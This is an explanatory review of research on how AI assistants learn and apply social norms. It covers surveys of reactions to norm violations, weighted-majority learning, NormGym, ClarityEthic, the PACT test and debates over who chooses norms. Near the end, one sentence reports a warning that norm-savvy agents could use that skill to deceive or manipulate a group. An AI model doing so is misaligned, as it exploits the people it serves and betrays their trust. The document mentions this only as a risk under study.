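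Real communities give weaker signals than either simulation. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how others would react to 450 everyday norm violations in the United States. For strangers, "do nothing" made up about 60% of the responses, compared with 22% for family and close friends. People also expected gossip, which the offender may never hear. An agent that treats every unpunished act as permitted would therefore miss many norms.

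Six models that answered the same questions predicted too much punishment, especially gossip and confrontation. An agent built on such a model might expect disapproval where people would let the matter pass.

### Using written norms and observation together

An AI system can use both written norms and observation. It could start from the written norms and correct them as it sees how people react, much as a new employee reads the handbook and then finds out which parts colleagues take seriously.

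*Normative Modules* (2024) offers some direct evidence from a simulated community of agents. More than one institution announces rules, but the community enforces the rules of only one. It criticizes agents who break those rules, for example by picking apples where the custom is to pick berries. A newcomer has to learn which institution to obey.

It does this with the weighted majority algorithm, which gives each source a weight. In the standard version, a source with weight w that makes a wrong prediction drops to

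w′ = βw

where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, a source that has been wrong three times keeps an eighth of its original weight. The newcomer successfully learned to disobey the institution that the community ignored when there were more agents to learn from. An assistant could in principle weigh a guidebook, a company handbook and a norm generator in the same way, according to how well each predicts people's reactions.

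Models can also write down norms they infer from observation. In NormGym, each model writes its guess about the norm during the learning period and then works from that sentence. Claude Opus 5 completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of trials in the familiar setting and 51.3% in new ones, so the written guess transferred well.

When norms change, an agent needs a way to revise what it has learned. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews earlier methods from research on multi-agent systems. Some use sanctions to distinguish a society's norms from personal habits, while others adjust gradually to shifting norms instead of learning from scratch.

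These studies show that the parts can work, mostly in simple simulations. None of them gives a current model a partly outdated list of norms, lets it observe a real group, and compares the result with using the list or observation alone.

### Two norms for one act

Observing a group doesn't settle what to do when its norms conflict. A formal system can rank the norms in advance, but someone has to choose the ranking. In *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead have a system called ClarityEthic write a norm for each side of the conflict. For someone who wants to report a crime they witnessed, it might write that one should be brave and report it, and that it is OK to protect oneself from danger.

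ClarityEthic consists of three small language models. The first writes one reason for and one against a given act, the second condenses each reason into a norm, and the third scores whether people would support or oppose the act. The training data pairs each norm with one act that follows it and one that breaks it. ChatGPT wrote the reasons in that data.

Further training teaches the system which acts involve the same norm. Let s be an act that follows a norm, o an act that breaks it, and u an act governed by another norm. If d is the distance between the norms the system writes for two acts, the training reduces

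max(0, d(s, o) − d(s, u) + α)

This is zero when the norms for s and o are closer together than the norms for s and u by at least the margin α. So being honest with friends and lying to them should both lead to a norm about lying, even though people judge the two acts differently.

The table shows how often several systems matched the majority's verdict on two sets of moral judgements.

| System | Moral Stories | ETHICS |
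|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| ChatGPT, arguing both sides first | 78.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, arguing both sides first | 78.0% | 71.5% |
| T5, fine-tuned on verdicts | 80.6% | 70.5% |
| ClarityEthic, built on T5 | 83.8% | 76.1% |

ChatGPT and GPT-4o did better on both tests when asked to argue both sides before choosing an answer, though the gains on ETHICS were small. These models are old, and a current one may consider both sides without being asked.

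ClarityEthic's own score doesn't depend on the norms it generates, because the model that gives the verdict receives only the act as input, although its training also included norms and reasons. The two norms accompany the verdict as explanations, and a reader can't assume that they caused it. On a scale from 1 to 3, people rated ClarityEthic's norms higher than GPT-4o's for relevance (2.28 against 2.08) but slightly lower for plausibility (2.42 against 2.50).

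The tests also score the system on agreement with the majority, so they don't show whether it recognises a real dispute. In one case, a woman stays silent about a crime. The system gave 0.955 to the side that says it is bad to be a snitch and 0.995 to the side that says it is good to speak up. The final verdict, "oppose", doesn't show how close the scores were. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an act can involve more than two norms and that norms differ between cultures, but their tests cover neither case.

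### What the culture expects and what the person wants

Someone can accept that a norm exists and still not want to follow it. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a test of whether models side with the norm or the person's preference. Each scene sets a norm from NormAd or CultureAtlas against a personal preference that GPT-4o wrote. At a meal in India, for example, the norm is to wait for the host, but the guest would rather start while the food is hot.

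The models differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often, while Mistral 7B almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it. Models relaxed norms more often for reasons of identity or health than for convenience, and more often in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian or Middle Eastern ones. The regional difference may reflect real differences in how strictly people enforce norms, but it could equally come from stereotypes in the training data.

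Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 of these scenes. Participants said what they would do and, separately, what would be socially appropriate. They agreed least when the scene was set in their own country. People seem to see more exceptions to customs they live with than to foreign ones. A norm collection written by outsiders, as NormBank was for most countries, may therefore make a country's norms look more settled than they are.

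Models often picked the same answer as most people but were poor at identifying scenes that people disagreed about. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's disagreement was at most 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. Telling a model to answer as a person of a given country, age and gender didn't reliably bring its answers closer to people's.

The preferences were invented, and the test allows only two answers. An adviser would often do better to explain what the hosts expect, suggest asking them about slippers, and leave the decision to the guest.

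### When a common practice becomes a duty

A system that supplies norms can also lead a model to mistake a common practice for a duty. If a collection records that young adults in some country often live with their parents until they marry, an assistant might tell a 25-year-old there that moving out would be wrong. This risk resembles the stereotyping that occurred when Gemini had web search, since in both cases a model infers too much from a true or half-true generalisation.

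Arif and colleagues tried to prevent this when they extracted norms from the Cultural Atlas. They told the extracting model to record a tendency only if the text presented it as expected, acceptable, discouraged or otherwise meaningful between people. "Divorce is uncommon" would not qualify on its own. Other collections could easily adopt the same filter, though it relies on the source distinguishing norms from common behavior.

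Under Anagnou and Salge's stricter test, a shared behaviour counts as a norm only if the group maintains it through its reactions and similar groups could have settled on something else. Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at one water hole, but this is not a norm because the landscape explains it. In a simulation, researchers can remove the agents' power to reward or punish each other and see whether the behaviour disappears. A collector can't do this in a real village, but can ask residents what would happen to someone who behaved differently.

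People's usual reactions to a violation are not always the ones they approve of. In the survey by Rai and colleagues, people expected observers to gossip about a violation but didn't think they should. The models were worse at predicting what observers should do than what they would do. Rai and colleagues worry that people who consult such models may come to believe that their neighbours are more punitive than they are, and change their behaviour as a result.

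### Who chooses the norms?

Written norms at least let people see what others have chosen for them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a list of principles is easier for the public to understand and debate than the judgements of thousands of crowdworkers. But companies write the specifications, and norm collections draw heavily on American workers, websites and language models.

In 2023, Anthropic tried a more open procedure, Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's standard principles. According to the same survey, AI companies have not meaningfully adopted such methods and have little incentive to give up control of their models.

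Governments that build their own models may have more reason to consult the public. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that they draft a constitution with varied groups of people, test it, collect criticism and revise it repeatedly. This would also help the constitution keep up with changing norms. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests drawing on law, because democracies already have public procedures for making it. Law is a natural source for rules on discrimination or privacy, but it rarely covers etiquette, such as when guests should start eating.

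Learning norms by observing a community still leaves the question of who chooses them. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) trains models on what online communities accept, without asking anyone to rate answers. The paper warns that acceptance reflects the views of active members and moderators. It no longer reflects the views of people who left because they disliked the norms.

An assistant can also leave a dispute open. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three ways to do this. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, take a particular perspective when asked, or give answers in the same proportions as the population. The first seems best suited to advice on manners, because a guest needs to know that some hosts would mind. The third would require models to know how divided people are, and they did poorly at this in PACT.

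### Following local norms, and where to stop

One reason for an agent to follow local norms is that other people are worse off when it doesn't. In NormGym, agents that were bad at learning the norm also made the rest of the community take longer to reach their goals. This holds even for arbitrary norms, such as how to queue, because a queue works only if everyone forms it the same way.

A single global standard can also serve people badly. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares assistants' answers with the norms of online advice communities. It argues that models trained to avoid telling people what to do are poorly suited to settings where good advice includes saying "you should act". This matters most for people who need urging to escape harm.

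One argument for limiting which norms a model follows is that a group can sincerely share a bad one. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a fair procedure for choosing norms doesn't guarantee good ones. The paper proposes a minimum standard that an AI's answers must meet whatever local rules require. Under this standard, a model could not make a false statement even if a law required it. If the law only required the model to leave something out, it could read the law narrowly, refuse, or disclose the omission.

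Minimum standards matter more when a system learns norms by observation, because a system that copies what a community accepts will also copy that community's exclusions. Wynn and colleagues add that agents skilled at fitting in could use that skill to deceive or manipulate a group.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Taking off one's shoes is a small inconvenience for most guests and matters to the hosts, so an assistant has good reason to recommend it. A norm that guests of one caste must eat separately burdens people who may have had no say in it. An assistant can tell a user that such a norm exists, which may help them prepare, without advising anyone to enforce it. Many cases fall between these two, such as a dress code that some women in a community value and others resent. A floor can settle such a case only if the people who wrote it have already taken a side.
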